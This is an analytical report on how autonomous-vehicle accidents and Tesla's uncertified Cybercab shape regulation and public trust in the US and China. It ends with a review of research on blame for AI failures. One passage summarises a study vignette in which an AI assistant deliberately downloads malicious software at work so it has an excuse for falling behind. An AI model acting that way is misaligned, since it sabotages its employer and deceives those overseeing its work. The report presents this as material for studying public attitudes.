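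An exemption would have covered Tesla's first 1,000 cars, since the limit is 2,500 a year. But Tesla wants to build millions of Cybercabs, far more than an exemption allows. Applying for one would also have undermined its claim that the car already complied.

### Tesla's case, and where the investigation stands

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that self-certification is the normal procedure in the United States, so Tesla was not unusual in using it. A company needs an exemption only if its car does not meet a federal safety standard. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car, and Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the company had been "open and honest" with the agency about the Cybercab for years.

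The dispute is about whether the car complies. Lambert thinks Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that does all the driving itself. NHTSA seems to expect this, because it asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable. The argument is plausible for some equipment. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, has said that federal standards don't require a steering wheel, although they refer to one indirectly. The argument is harder to make for the brakes, because the brake standard plainly calls for a foot control.

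NHTSA asked how Tesla had dealt with mirrors and with turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Removing such controls could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

Tesla may also have broken the law by certifying the car carelessly. Federal law forbids a company to certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading. Tesla should have learned from Zoox's experience, because NHTSA had already investigated Zoox's similar car, found apparent violations and steered the company towards an exemption. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called Tesla's decision to ignore that precedent "gobsmacking", as quoted in Techdirt's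 *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026).

Tesla's choice is better evidence of its tolerance for legal risk than of its tolerance for accidents, and it does not show that the Cybercab drives badly. A missing brake pedal does not make a crash more likely in a car that nobody is supposed to drive. It does remove a backup, because passengers cannot take control in an emergency and a firefighter cannot get in and drive the car away. Zoox's car has the same drawback, but Zoox has NHTSA's permission.

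NHTSA wanted Tesla's answers by 30 September but extended the deadline to 30 October after Tesla asked for eight more weeks. Tesla answered, but the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA had not announced a decision when Rivers reported this on 6 November. Until it does, other companies can see that Tesla is still operating, but not the legal argument it is relying on.

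### Are the rules moving towards Tesla?

Federal regulators are working to adapt their rules to cars like the Cybercab. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances as other cars. The agency extended the deadline for comments to 26 August, eight days before the Cybercab entered service. By September it said it was working on eight such changes, including to the rules on wipers, lights and mirrors. Once these are complete, companies may no longer need exemptions, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

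Tesla's decision to launch without an exemption cannot have started this work, because NHTSA had already proposed the brake change. Tesla may have influenced the agency earlier, since it had discussed the Cybercab with officials for years. But Zoox had been challenging the same rules since 2022, and the changes would remove its limit of 2,500 cars a year. They would also help any other company that wants to build robotaxis without human controls, whether or not it sought an exemption.

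The timing of the rule changes matters more than their direction. If NHTSA finishes the new rules soon, Tesla will have operated for months under the old ones, while a company that waited would have earned nothing. NHTSA also announced in July that it would write a rule giving itself discretion to exempt vehicles built before the exemption took effect. That could help any company with a stock of unapproved cars, and it makes building cars before seeking an exemption less risky.

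NHTSA did, however, open an investigation into Tesla, and said then that existing standards remained in force until it finished changing them. A finding against Tesla could be expensive, because adding a brake pedal would mean physically modifying the cars. The maximum penalty for failing to answer the Special Order is less of a threat. It is about $139 million, which is $139,000 for each of the estimated 1,000 Cybercabs but would be only $139 per car if Tesla built a million.

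Investors' reaction wasn't clear either. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Tesla's shares rose more than 5% on the day of the launch. They fell about 6% the next day. Stan attributed the fall to both the investigation and a disappointing update about the Cybercab, so we can't tell how much the legal risk mattered.

Rivals will probably learn most from how the investigation ends. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, or drops the matter once the new rules are in force, Zoox's years of negotiation will look like a mistake. The next company with an unusual car would have good reason to certify it and wait for NHTSA to ask questions. If NHTSA makes Tesla take the Cybercabs off the road, applying for an exemption will look like the faster route.

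### Waymo's recalls and the effect of exposure

Waymo avoided this legal trouble by adapting ordinary cars, but those cars have made serious driving errors. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 such incidents in the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo said that it had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 to fix the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into why the incidents had continued. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after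 the update.

In one case, a car stopped for a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Better driving software might not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly before the operator became involved.

Waymo's large number of incidents partly reflects how much its cars drive. Suppose a careless company has one incident per million miles and drives one million miles, while a careful company has 0.2 incidents per million miles and drives 20 million. The careful company can expect four incidents and the careless company one, even though the careful company's rate is one-fifth as high.

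Luck makes the comparison even more misleading. If incidents occur at random, the careless company has a 37% chance of having none, while the careful one has a 2% chance. If both companies drive their miles at a steady pace over the same period, the careful company has an 80% chance of having the first incident. An accident that leads to new rules for everyone may therefore come from the largest company rather than the most reckless one.

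Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles and Tesla's robotaxis roughly 10 million, a gap about as large as the one in this example. Tesla's cars could have had 20 times as many accidents per mile as Waymo's without having more in total, but they could also be safer than Waymo's.

| Company | Exposure | Some known problems | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 200 million miles by February 2026 | Construction-zone recall; 19 school-bus incidents recorded in Austin | The school-bus count comes from one district |
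| Tesla | More than 10 million robotaxi miles by December 2026 | Late crash reports; alleged speeding in school zones | The mileage may include supervised driving |
| Zoox | 105 cars in its demonstration fleet in summer 2026 | Software recall over driving in heavy smoke | The size of a fleet does not show how far it drove |

Some of this evidence is thin, including the allegation about Tesla. In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) listed one complaint and three social media reports, with no crashes or injuries. Zoox's smoke recall, which TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentioned, is no easier to compare with Waymo's problems.

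Most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so it is impossible to calculate their crash rates from crash reports, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers (ABC News). Companies also report minor bumps that human drivers wouldn't, which makes their raw crash counts look worse than those for ordinary cars.

Waymo has published more safety data than most developers. Its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo has an interest in that result, and the analysis ends before the construction-zone recall. But publishing its mileage helps outsiders check its claims, which is some evidence of a careful attitude.

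A company can be more careful than its rivals in general and still take too much risk with a particular problem, as Waymo's handling of school buses suggests. Waymo responded cautiously to bad news when it suspended freeway service. With school buses, it relied on a software update and kept its cars running, and the update did not stop the violations. A fair judgment of the 19 school-bus incidents would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars had met and how often human drivers pass them. But the continued incidents are worrying at any mileage, because Waymo had said that it had fixed the problem.

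### Waymo's part in the federal plan

In July 2026 Morrison described a plan for the first federal tests of how automated cars behave on the road. NHTSA would first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a car needs, meaning the situations it must be able to handle, and then set tests to measure them. Morrison wanted the standards to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know for certain whether its car passed. He aimed to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Reason reported that companies would still certify their own cars.

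Claims Journal described the plan as a response to recent mishaps, citing Waymo's in construction zones and around school buses. Morrison separately called on all self-driving companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, and NHTSA planned to meet with developers about the problem. San Francisco officials had made the same complaint about Cruise and Waymo three years earlier, before California wrote its own rules on it.

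Those incidents probably did not prompt the federal plan. When NHTSA proposed the brake change in June, it said it had already begun developing performance standards. The administration also wanted national standards for a separate reason, to replace the patchwork of state rules. At most, Waymo's mistakes seem to have made the work more urgent and influenced which situations the tests would cover.

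If NHTSA finishes the tests, they will also apply to Tesla and Zoox. They could matter more to Tesla than to Waymo, because Tesla's driving software relies on cameras alone, a design that has drawn a lot of criticism. The current rules don't test that software, and Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that this made it easier for Tesla to certify the Cybercab. Waymo's mistakes may therefore help bring about the first federal driving test that Tesla has to pass.

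### Did Waymo or Zoox take more risks because of Tesla?

Zoox became more cautious in its legal strategy as Tesla became bolder. It applied for its first exemption in June 2025, the month Tesla opened its Austin service, and later sought a second. Competitive pressure from Tesla would have pushed Zoox towards charging for rides without permission. Its choice is only modest evidence that it could resist that pressure, because NHTSA had already found apparent violations in its cars and it may have had no alternative.

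Tesla may have taken its argument from Zoox. Axios described it as essentially the one Zoox had tried in 2022. Zoox's attempt had failed, so Tesla probably made the argument because conditions had changed. NHTSA was now rewriting the standards, and Tesla thought it had a good relationship with the agency.

Waymo made its cars drive more assertively in 2025. It told The Wall Street Journal that it needed the change to expand in a busy city such as San Francisco. Cars that hesitate too long can obstruct traffic, which was the city's main complaint about robotaxis in 2023. That reason has nothing to do with Tesla, although a company responding to pressure from a competitor would be unlikely to say so.

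Waymo also opened freeway service to the public in November 2025, about five months after Tesla's launch. It had been carrying employees in driverless cars on Phoenix freeways since January 2024, so its freeway work began before Tesla launched, though the timing of the public opening could reflect competitive pressure. When its cars mishandled construction zones, Waymo suspended the freeway service, even though Tesla was expanding. A company that feared losing its lead most would probably have tried to keep the service open while it worked on a fix.

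No known document or testimony attributes any of these changes to Tesla, although internal decisions could still come to light. For now, the changes at Waymo and Zoox with the clearest dates have other explanations that fit at least as well.

The evidence is clearer that both companies advertised their caution. Waymo called its expansion to new cities "safe, routine, ready" in November 2025, and later made its "false summit" remark. When Zoox won its exemption, its chief executive, Aicha Evans, said the company was maintaining "the highest standards of safety". Such statements are easy to make and don't show that caution won either company any customers. Waymo had more cars and had completed more trips than Tesla when the Cybercab launched, but it had started carrying passengers years earlier.

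Tesla's position behind Waymo explains its own risk-taking better than it explains Waymo's decisions. Like Uber in 2018, Tesla resembled the runner-up in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Waymo's lead may have been large enough for it to ignore Tesla so far. If Tesla closes the gap, Waymo's next decisions about freeways, new cities and school buses will be a better test of whether a bold rival can change Waymo's behaviour.

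## Did crashes in China bring new rules for every carmaker?

After three people died in a Xiaomi electric car in March 2025, China tightened its rules on driver assistance for every carmaker. The government had already begun most of that work, so the crash probably affected the timing and some of the details more than the decision to regulate. A year later, Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, and officials reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits to any company for about three months. The Wuhan outage is the clearer case of one company's failure leading to restrictions on its rivals, whereas California and Arizona had suspended only the company at fault.

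### The race to put driver assistance in cheap cars

On 10 February 2025 BYD, China's best-selling carmaker, started selling 21 models with a driver-assistance system called "God's Eye". The cheapest cost 69,800 yuan (about $9,555), and analysts expected a price war, according to Reuters' *BYD cuts entry price for smart EVs to below US$10,000* (2025). The next day, shares in its rivals Li Auto, Xpeng and Geely fell 6% to 10%, while BYD's rose more than 4%, Fortune (2025) reported. Investors evidently thought BYD's rivals would lose sales or have to cut their prices.

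Carmakers were watching one another. Jiemian's *BYD pushes high-level ADAS mainstream in affordable EVs* reported that one day before BYD's event, the carmaker Changan announced a plan to put laser sensors in cars costing about 100,000 yuan. Geely and Chery announced price cuts and partnerships with the technology company Huawei. BYD itself had come late to autonomous driving after initially being sceptical of it, according to Caixin's *How BYD Lowered the Bar for Buying a Smart Car in China* (2025).

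BYD also moved fast, taking 130 days from approving the project to passing its internal quality checks. Staff worked heavy overtime, and the company held its launch event immediately afterwards. That pace is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that BYD skipped any tests, because a company of its size can put many engineers on one project.

There is less evidence about marketing. Huang and Chen report in *BYD unveils smart driving system 'God's Eye' with low-cost goals* that competitors questioned what God's Eye could do, though they had an obvious interest in doubting it. Two months later the government told carmakers in general to stop exaggerating, so BYD was probably not the only one doing so. Carmakers matched one another's features and prices, and possibly their exaggerated claims, but none of these accounts describes a company dropping a safety precaution because a rival had.

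### The Xiaomi crash

Xiaomi, best known for its phones, had a hit with its first car, the SU7. On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7 was approaching roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province at 116 km/h (72 mph). Its driver-assistance system was on, controlling the car's speed, lane changes and exits.

According to the data Xiaomi released, the system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had warned the driver about not holding the wheel. It then warned of an obstacle. The driver took over within a second, and about three seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. The car burned, and all three people in it died.

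The driver had about four seconds from the obstacle warning to the impact. On a dry road, a car at 116 km/h needs roughly 60 metres to stop under full braking, plus another 32 metres for every second the driver takes to react. Four seconds might have been enough for a driver who was already watching the barrier approach, but it was very little for one who had to look up and work out what was wrong.

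Xiaomi published partial data two days after the crash and gave its driving and system data to the police. So it acknowledged early that its system had been in use, which was the most damaging fact for the company. But Fortune (2025) reported that Xiaomi's first statement gave no details of deaths or injuries. The timeline also comes from Xiaomi, which had an interest in showing that its car had given a warning and that a human was in control at the end.

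### Was Xiaomi more reckless than its rivals?

There is little sign that Xiaomi was taking more risk than its rivals. Dozens of Chinese carmakers were promoting similar systems, and the crash put pressure on all of them, according to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025). Roadworks are also hard for much more advanced systems, as Waymo's 2026 recall showed. The crashed car had the less advanced of Xiaomi's systems, according to TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (2025), but carmakers across the industry were competing to sell simpler systems on cheaper cars.

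Comparing how much risk each company took would require crash rates for its system, adjusted for the roads people used it on, and no known data allow that. Even a list of fatal crashes might mislead, because Chinese authorities have allegedly censored reports of deadly crashes involving autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). Xiaomi was famous and its car was popular, so a crash involving an SU7 was more likely to become national news than one involving an obscure model. On the available evidence, Xiaomi seems to have stood out because its crash drew attention, not because it took the most risk.

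### What the government had already planned

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees carmakers, summoned them to a meeting 18 days after the crash. The ministry had been working on rules for driver assistance since the year before the crash, though Caixin's *State Reins In Autonomous Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025) presented its orders at the meeting as a response to Xiaomi.

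| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The ministry starts work on a mandatory standard for driver assistance |
| 25 February 2025 | The ministry and the market regulator issue a notice on driver assistance and software updates |
| 29 March 2025 | The Xiaomi SU7 crashes |
| 16 April 2025 | The ministry meets carmakers |
| 17 September 2025 | The ministry publishes a draft of the standard |
| April 2026 | The ministry opens a nearly final draft to a week of comments |
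| 27 June 2026 | Regulators approve the standard |
| 1 January 2027 | The standard is due to take effect |

The February notice already required carmakers to report software updates to the government before sending them to customers' cars, and to get approval for major changes. The ministry later said it had called the April meeting to explain those rules, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*. That explanation may be true but incomplete. The ministry might well have explained a new notice within two months anyway, but the three deaths gave it more reason to be strict and made carmakers more likely to listen.

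Some of what officials asked for at the meeting does look like a reaction. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) describes a transcript in which officials told carmakers not to use the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" when advertising driver assistance. Xalq Qazeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector* reports that, according to minutes that circulated on social media, officials also called for carmakers to stop testing driver-assistance software on the public, update it less often and call it "combined assisted driving".

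The ministry's published account was milder, saying that it had told carmakers to test their systems rigorously, explain their limits and avoid exaggeration, according to Xiao (2025), in *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*. The evidence for the stricter demands comes from leaked records, though one person who attended confirmed the transcript to Reuters. A Chinese carmaker probably cannot ignore such demands even if they never appear in a regulation, because the same ministry decides whether it may sell its next model.

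The mandatory standard applies across the industry, but the crash did not start it. Work on the standard began in 2024, and in March of that year a United Nations forum published an international regulation for the same kind of system, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The drafters drew on that regulation, so foreign practice explains the standard's existence at least as well as anything Xiaomi did. The crash may have influenced the standard's contents. In *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, Ge (2025) wrote that the draft appeared amid growing public concern about these systems and mentioned the SU7, but did not connect the crash to any particular clause.

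China's reputation for acting quickly is therefore only partly deserved here. Officials could instruct the whole industry within three weeks of a crash, but the binding standard will take effect 21 months after that crash and more than two years after drafting began.

### What the standard requires

As of early December 2026, the standard is final but not yet in force. It covers systems that keep a car in one lane, systems that can change lanes, and navigation systems that follow a route, like the one in the SU7. It sets requirements for how each kind performs, what data the car records, how the system communicates with the driver, and how carmakers instruct and train their customers, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Testers will assess the systems on a track and on the road and review the manufacturer's documents (Gasgoo's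 *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026)).

The ministry's September 2025 draft required a system to sound increasingly urgent alarms when the driver let go of the wheel or looked away from the road, and to disable itself for at least 30 minutes if the driver did not respond. The April 2026 draft also barred drivers who let go or looked away too many times from switching the system back on for a set period, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

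A rule like that might have helped in Anhui. Xiaomi's car had already detected that the driver wasn't holding the wheel, and a strict enough limit could have shut the system off before the car reached the roadworks. But the rule wouldn't protect a driver who holds the wheel, looks ahead and trusts the car to brake, because that driver's safety depends on how early the system detects a barrier.

### Did careful carmakers pay as much as careless ones?

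There are no published figures on what compliance costs each company, so we can only infer this from the rules. A carmaker that already monitors drivers well and records crash data has less to add than one that doesn't. The standard should therefore cost careless companies more, which is an advantage over a rule that costs every company the same, like the one in the two-firm race.

The standard may, however, weigh most heavily on companies that sell driver assistance in cheap cars, however careful they are, because a driver-monitoring camera costs about the same in a $10,000 car as in a $50,000 one. Those companies had some say in the standard, since BYD, Geely and Changan helped draft it, along with Xiaomi, Tesla and several foreign carmakers. The September draft also gave models already on sale an extra year to comply, until January 2028, and another year after that for data recording,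 according to SESEC's *Call for Comments on National Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance System*.

The limits on software updates apply more evenly to all carmakers, which has both drawbacks and benefits. A carmaker that tests its updates thoroughly must file the same paperwork as one that rushes them, and the process might delay a fix for a real fault. But a company that wants to spend three more months testing has less reason to fear that a rival will release a half-finished version first. If officials enforce the reported ban on testing with the public, no carmaker in China can gather data from customers the way Tesla did with its beta software in the United States. That would remove some of the competitive pressure on careful companies, which a penalty aimed at Xiaomi alone could not have done.

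The advertising limits did the most harm to companies that had exaggerated the most. They may also stop a company with a better system from saying so in terms customers know. Neither these limits nor the update rules visibly reduced demand. Driver assistance was in about 63% of new cars sold from January to July 2025, according to Caixin's *China Drafts Rule to Disable Assisted-Driving Systems for Inattentive Drivers* (2025). The share was 70% in the first part of 2026.

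### Baidu's outage and the permit freeze

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Passengers were stranded, but police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police thought a system fault was the likely cause.

The response also affected Baidu's competitors. In April, three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their programmes. The government also stopped issuing new permits, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could keep running the cars they had, but they could not add more, start new tests or enter another city. Baidu's shares fell as much as 3.9% on the day of the report, and those of its rivals Pony AI and WeRide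 fell about 2%.

This was at least the second freeze linked to Baidu. In late 2024, regulators stopped approvals for several months after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. Baidu's rivals also missed out on permits because its expansion was unpopular, which had little to do with how safely its cars drove. A company can therefore bring restrictions on its competitors by being the largest and most visible.

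It is unclear how complete the 2026 freeze was. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. State media denied that there had been a "comprehensive suspension", according to The Bamboo Works, which also judged that the incident had not significantly slowed Pony AI. Pony AI had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June, but that total doesn't show how many it added in China during the freeze. Shenzhen passed looser rules for driverless cars in May (Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026)). However, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), in the business publication 虎嗅网, cited Caixin as reporting that several companies' expansion had slowed. These accounts could both be right if the freeze was stricter in some cities than in others, or if companies were still using permits they already held.

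By late July, officials had finished an industry-wide review and some cities were issuing permits again, with one of the first going to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In October, Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, and a Volkswagen joint venture received permission to test a Level 3 system in Hefei (China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026)). Baidu waited longer in Wuhan. By November it had resumed service in parts of the city but was still running road tests in one large district to prepare for a gradual return. It was growing quickly elsewhere, and its fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% in the third quarter.

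Officials thus combined a short freeze on everyone with a much longer restriction on Baidu in the city where its cars had failed. The freeze still spread the burden crudely, because it hurt companies more the more they had planned to grow. A small, careful company about to enter its first city could lose more than Baidu, which already had hundreds of cars in more than a dozen cities.

In August the ministry announced a lasting rule for the whole field, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. From July 2027 manufacturers will have to test them in simulation, on closed sites and on the road, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The outage probably did not prompt the standard, because the government had issued a non-binding version in 2024 and Sidley was already describing the proposal three weeks after the cars stopped.

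The freeze could have made other fleets safer if their operators had learned from the review what went wrong in Wuhan. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the cause. Unless officials told them privately, Baidu's rivals had lost months of expansion without learning whether their own cars could fail in the same way.

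## When is an accident blamed on one company, and when on the whole technology?

A few days after California suspended Cruise, Reilly Brennan, an investor in transport technology, said that a company's failures count against the whole field even though its successes are credited only to itself (Hull and Welch). Experiments partly support him. People who learn that one AI system has failed tend to expect others to fail too. But customers and officials can also tell companies apart, especially when they have reason to think the others differ from the one that failed.

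An accident at one company can hurt its rivals through contagion, a loss of trust in every company. It can also give careful rivals a competitive gain if customers or investors leave the company that failed.

A scandal at one company can damage its competitors' reputations and also send them customers. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests. Bachmann and colleagues, cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), estimated that the damage to reputation cut other German carmakers' annual US sales by 34.6%. Customers leaving Volkswagen offset about a third of this, so the net loss was 23.5%.

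A rival benefited more visibly after a 2007 analysis raised concerns that the diabetes drug Avandia harmed the heart. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, Avandia's share of prescriptions for its class of drugs fell from 56% to 19% in the Northeast. Use of its rival, pioglitazone, rose. Avandia's rival probably fared better than Volkswagen's partly because doctors had evidence against one particular drug and a similar one to prescribe instead, whereas a car buyer in 2015 could not easily check whether other German carmakers had cheated too.

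### What share prices can show

Economists often look for these effects in rivals' share prices. They estimate how much of a share's movement on the day of the news isn't explained by the market as a whole. Movement in the same direction as the troubled company's shares suggests contagion, and movement in the opposite direction suggests competitive gain (EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*). *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices* applied this test to 676 layoff announcements. The test shows only the net effect, so a rival that lost and gained equally would seem unaffected.

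No known study has applied the test to rivals after a self-driving crash. Doing so would be difficult in the United States because Uber's shares were not yet publicly traded in 2018. Waymo and Zoox belong to Alphabet and Amazon, which are so large that a change in the value of their robotaxis might barely move either company's share price.

Share prices of China's listed robotaxi companies offer a hint of contagion. Shares in Pony AI and WeRide fell along with Baidu's, though by less, on the day Bloomberg reported the permit freeze. But these falls aren't adjusted for the overall market's movement that day. The freeze also covered every company, so investors may have expected slower growth without losing confidence in Pony AI's or WeRide's cars.

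### Do people generalize more from AI failures?

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the most extensive experiments, 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 300 people from a nationally representative US sample read an adapted news article about errors in British welfare payments. Half read that an algorithm had made the errors, and half that a person had. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to miscalculate benefits in Arkansas.

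The average rating was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.35). If you picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating roughly 60% of the time.

This study alone can't rule out that people expect algorithms to make more mistakes, because nobody rated an algorithm without first reading about a failure. In a later study, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong, and the difference persisted. Participants also thought that algorithms were more alike than people were, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the difference. People who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalized as much as those who did badly.

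Three of the studies tested what might reduce the effect. The table gives the average rating of how likely a second decision-maker was to fail.

| What the researchers varied | Another algorithm | Another person | With the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learned that the algorithms had little in common | 5.28 | 4.39 | 4.64 |
| The second algorithm only assisted a person, who made the final decision | 5.39 | 4.60 | 4.30 |
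| The failure was a brand's, and participants rated another brand | 5.14 | 4.46 | 4.21 |

Each variation lowered the rating to about the level for a person. The brand result matters most here because it suggests that the public's reaction depends on how people classify an accident. Someone who blames Uber for the Tempe crash has less reason to distrust Waymo than someone who blames self-driving software. However, participants knew nothing about the second algorithm or brand, while many people in Phoenix or San Francisco have seen Waymo's cars for years.

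*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in different settings. People again generalized more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. Dai and colleagues attributed this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, whereas Longoni and colleagues emphasized a belief that AI systems are all alike.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If people think all systems are alike, a careful company should explain how its own differs. If they think AI can't learn, the company that failed could help the whole field by showing that it has fixed the problem. A failed fix, like Waymo's software update for school buses, might then be especially damaging to the company's rivals, though nobody has tested this.

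Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, used a better comparison. Some participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, while others read about one that did nothing wrong. The difference between the two groups shows how much the misconduct itself changed people's opinions.

In the first study, with about 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. After the chatbot's misconduct, participants' ratings of how likely chatbot assistants in general were to act immorally rose from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. After the human's misconduct, the ratings of human assistants rose from 2.67 to 3.49, and the two increases did not differ significantly. So people also generalize about humans when the group is narrow enough.

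In the second study, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people rated how likely AIs or humans in general were to act immorally. One AI's misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while one human's misconduct made almost no difference to the rating for humans (4.05 and 4.15). The double standard in the title refers to this difference in how far opinions moved. After reading about a malicious AI, participants still thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally.

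The result for human assistants suggests that the public might blame all robotaxi companies for one company's misconduct, even if it held people responsible rather than software, because there are few companies and they do much the same job. But a workplace assistant is very different from a car, and these participants gave their opinions just after reading a short invented story. They didn't have to choose between companies, and their opinions may not have lasted.

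### When a human shares control

Blame can also fall on the human in the car, which may protect both the company and its rivals. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans to assign blame for hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In cases where the software was driving and both it and the human who was supposed to step in failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants rated the human's blame at 73 on a 100-point scale and the software's at 57.

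The software's blame rating was about 68 when the backup was also software, even though it had made the same mistake. In a second study, the car or its maker got a blame rating of 76 when the car was fully automated, compared with 60 when a human was supervising. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed it about equally whether it was human or software, so they weren't generally lenient towards machines.

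The Tempe crash had the same structure, because the software failed to brake and the operator was looking at her phone. Awad and colleagues collected their data in 2017, before the crash, so it could not have influenced the answers. They pointed to an earlier example, the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that media reports can reveal people's attitudes, even though they may be unreliable about what happened.

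Awad and colleagues feared that the public would underreact to faulty software whenever a human had also made a mistake. Juries might then decide that carmakers weren't liable, and politicians would feel little pressure to regulate. Similarly, before the 1960s, Americans mostly blamed drivers for crashes, and manufacturers had little reason to make cars that protected people in a collision. Awad and colleagues suggested that federal rules might again be necessary.

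A more recent case counts against their prediction about juries. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a woman, although the driver admitted that his phone had distracted him (Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025)). He testified, "I trusted the technology too much." The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had misled customers about Autopilot and let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. The jury could therefore blame company decisions as well as a software error, whereas Awad's short descriptions included no such decisions. One verdict can't show how juries usually behave, and despite Axios' headline, it doesn't show that other carmakers became more cautious.

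If Awad and colleagues are right, removing safety operators should shift more blame to the software. As robotaxis spread, that could make people more likely to blame the whole technology for one company's accident, since they seem to generalize more readily about software than about drivers.

### Public opinion after Tempe

Surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) give some evidence of contagion after the Tempe crash.

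| Survey | US drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, weeks after the crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |

The rise in fear of self-driving cars was even steeper among drivers aged 20 to 37, from 49% to 64%. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, linked the overall rise to several recent incidents, including the fatal Uber crash. But a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also died that March, according to IndustryWeek's *Fear of Robot Rides Rises Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths*. Autopilot is driver assistance, but news reports often confuse it with automated driving (The Drive's *Most Americans Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars, AAA Says*), so the survey can't separate the effects of the two deaths.

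Fear had also fallen by 15 points during 2017, so this measure can change a lot without a famous crash. In 2019 fear was still eight points above its December 2017 level (Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019)). The crash may have had a lasting effect, or the December figure may have been unusually low.

AAA didn't ask about individual companies, so people may still have trusted Waymo more than Uber. The increase in fear didn't stop Waymo from opening its Phoenix service that December. Public fear can therefore spread from one company to others and do little harm to those whose permits and funding don't depend on opinion polls.

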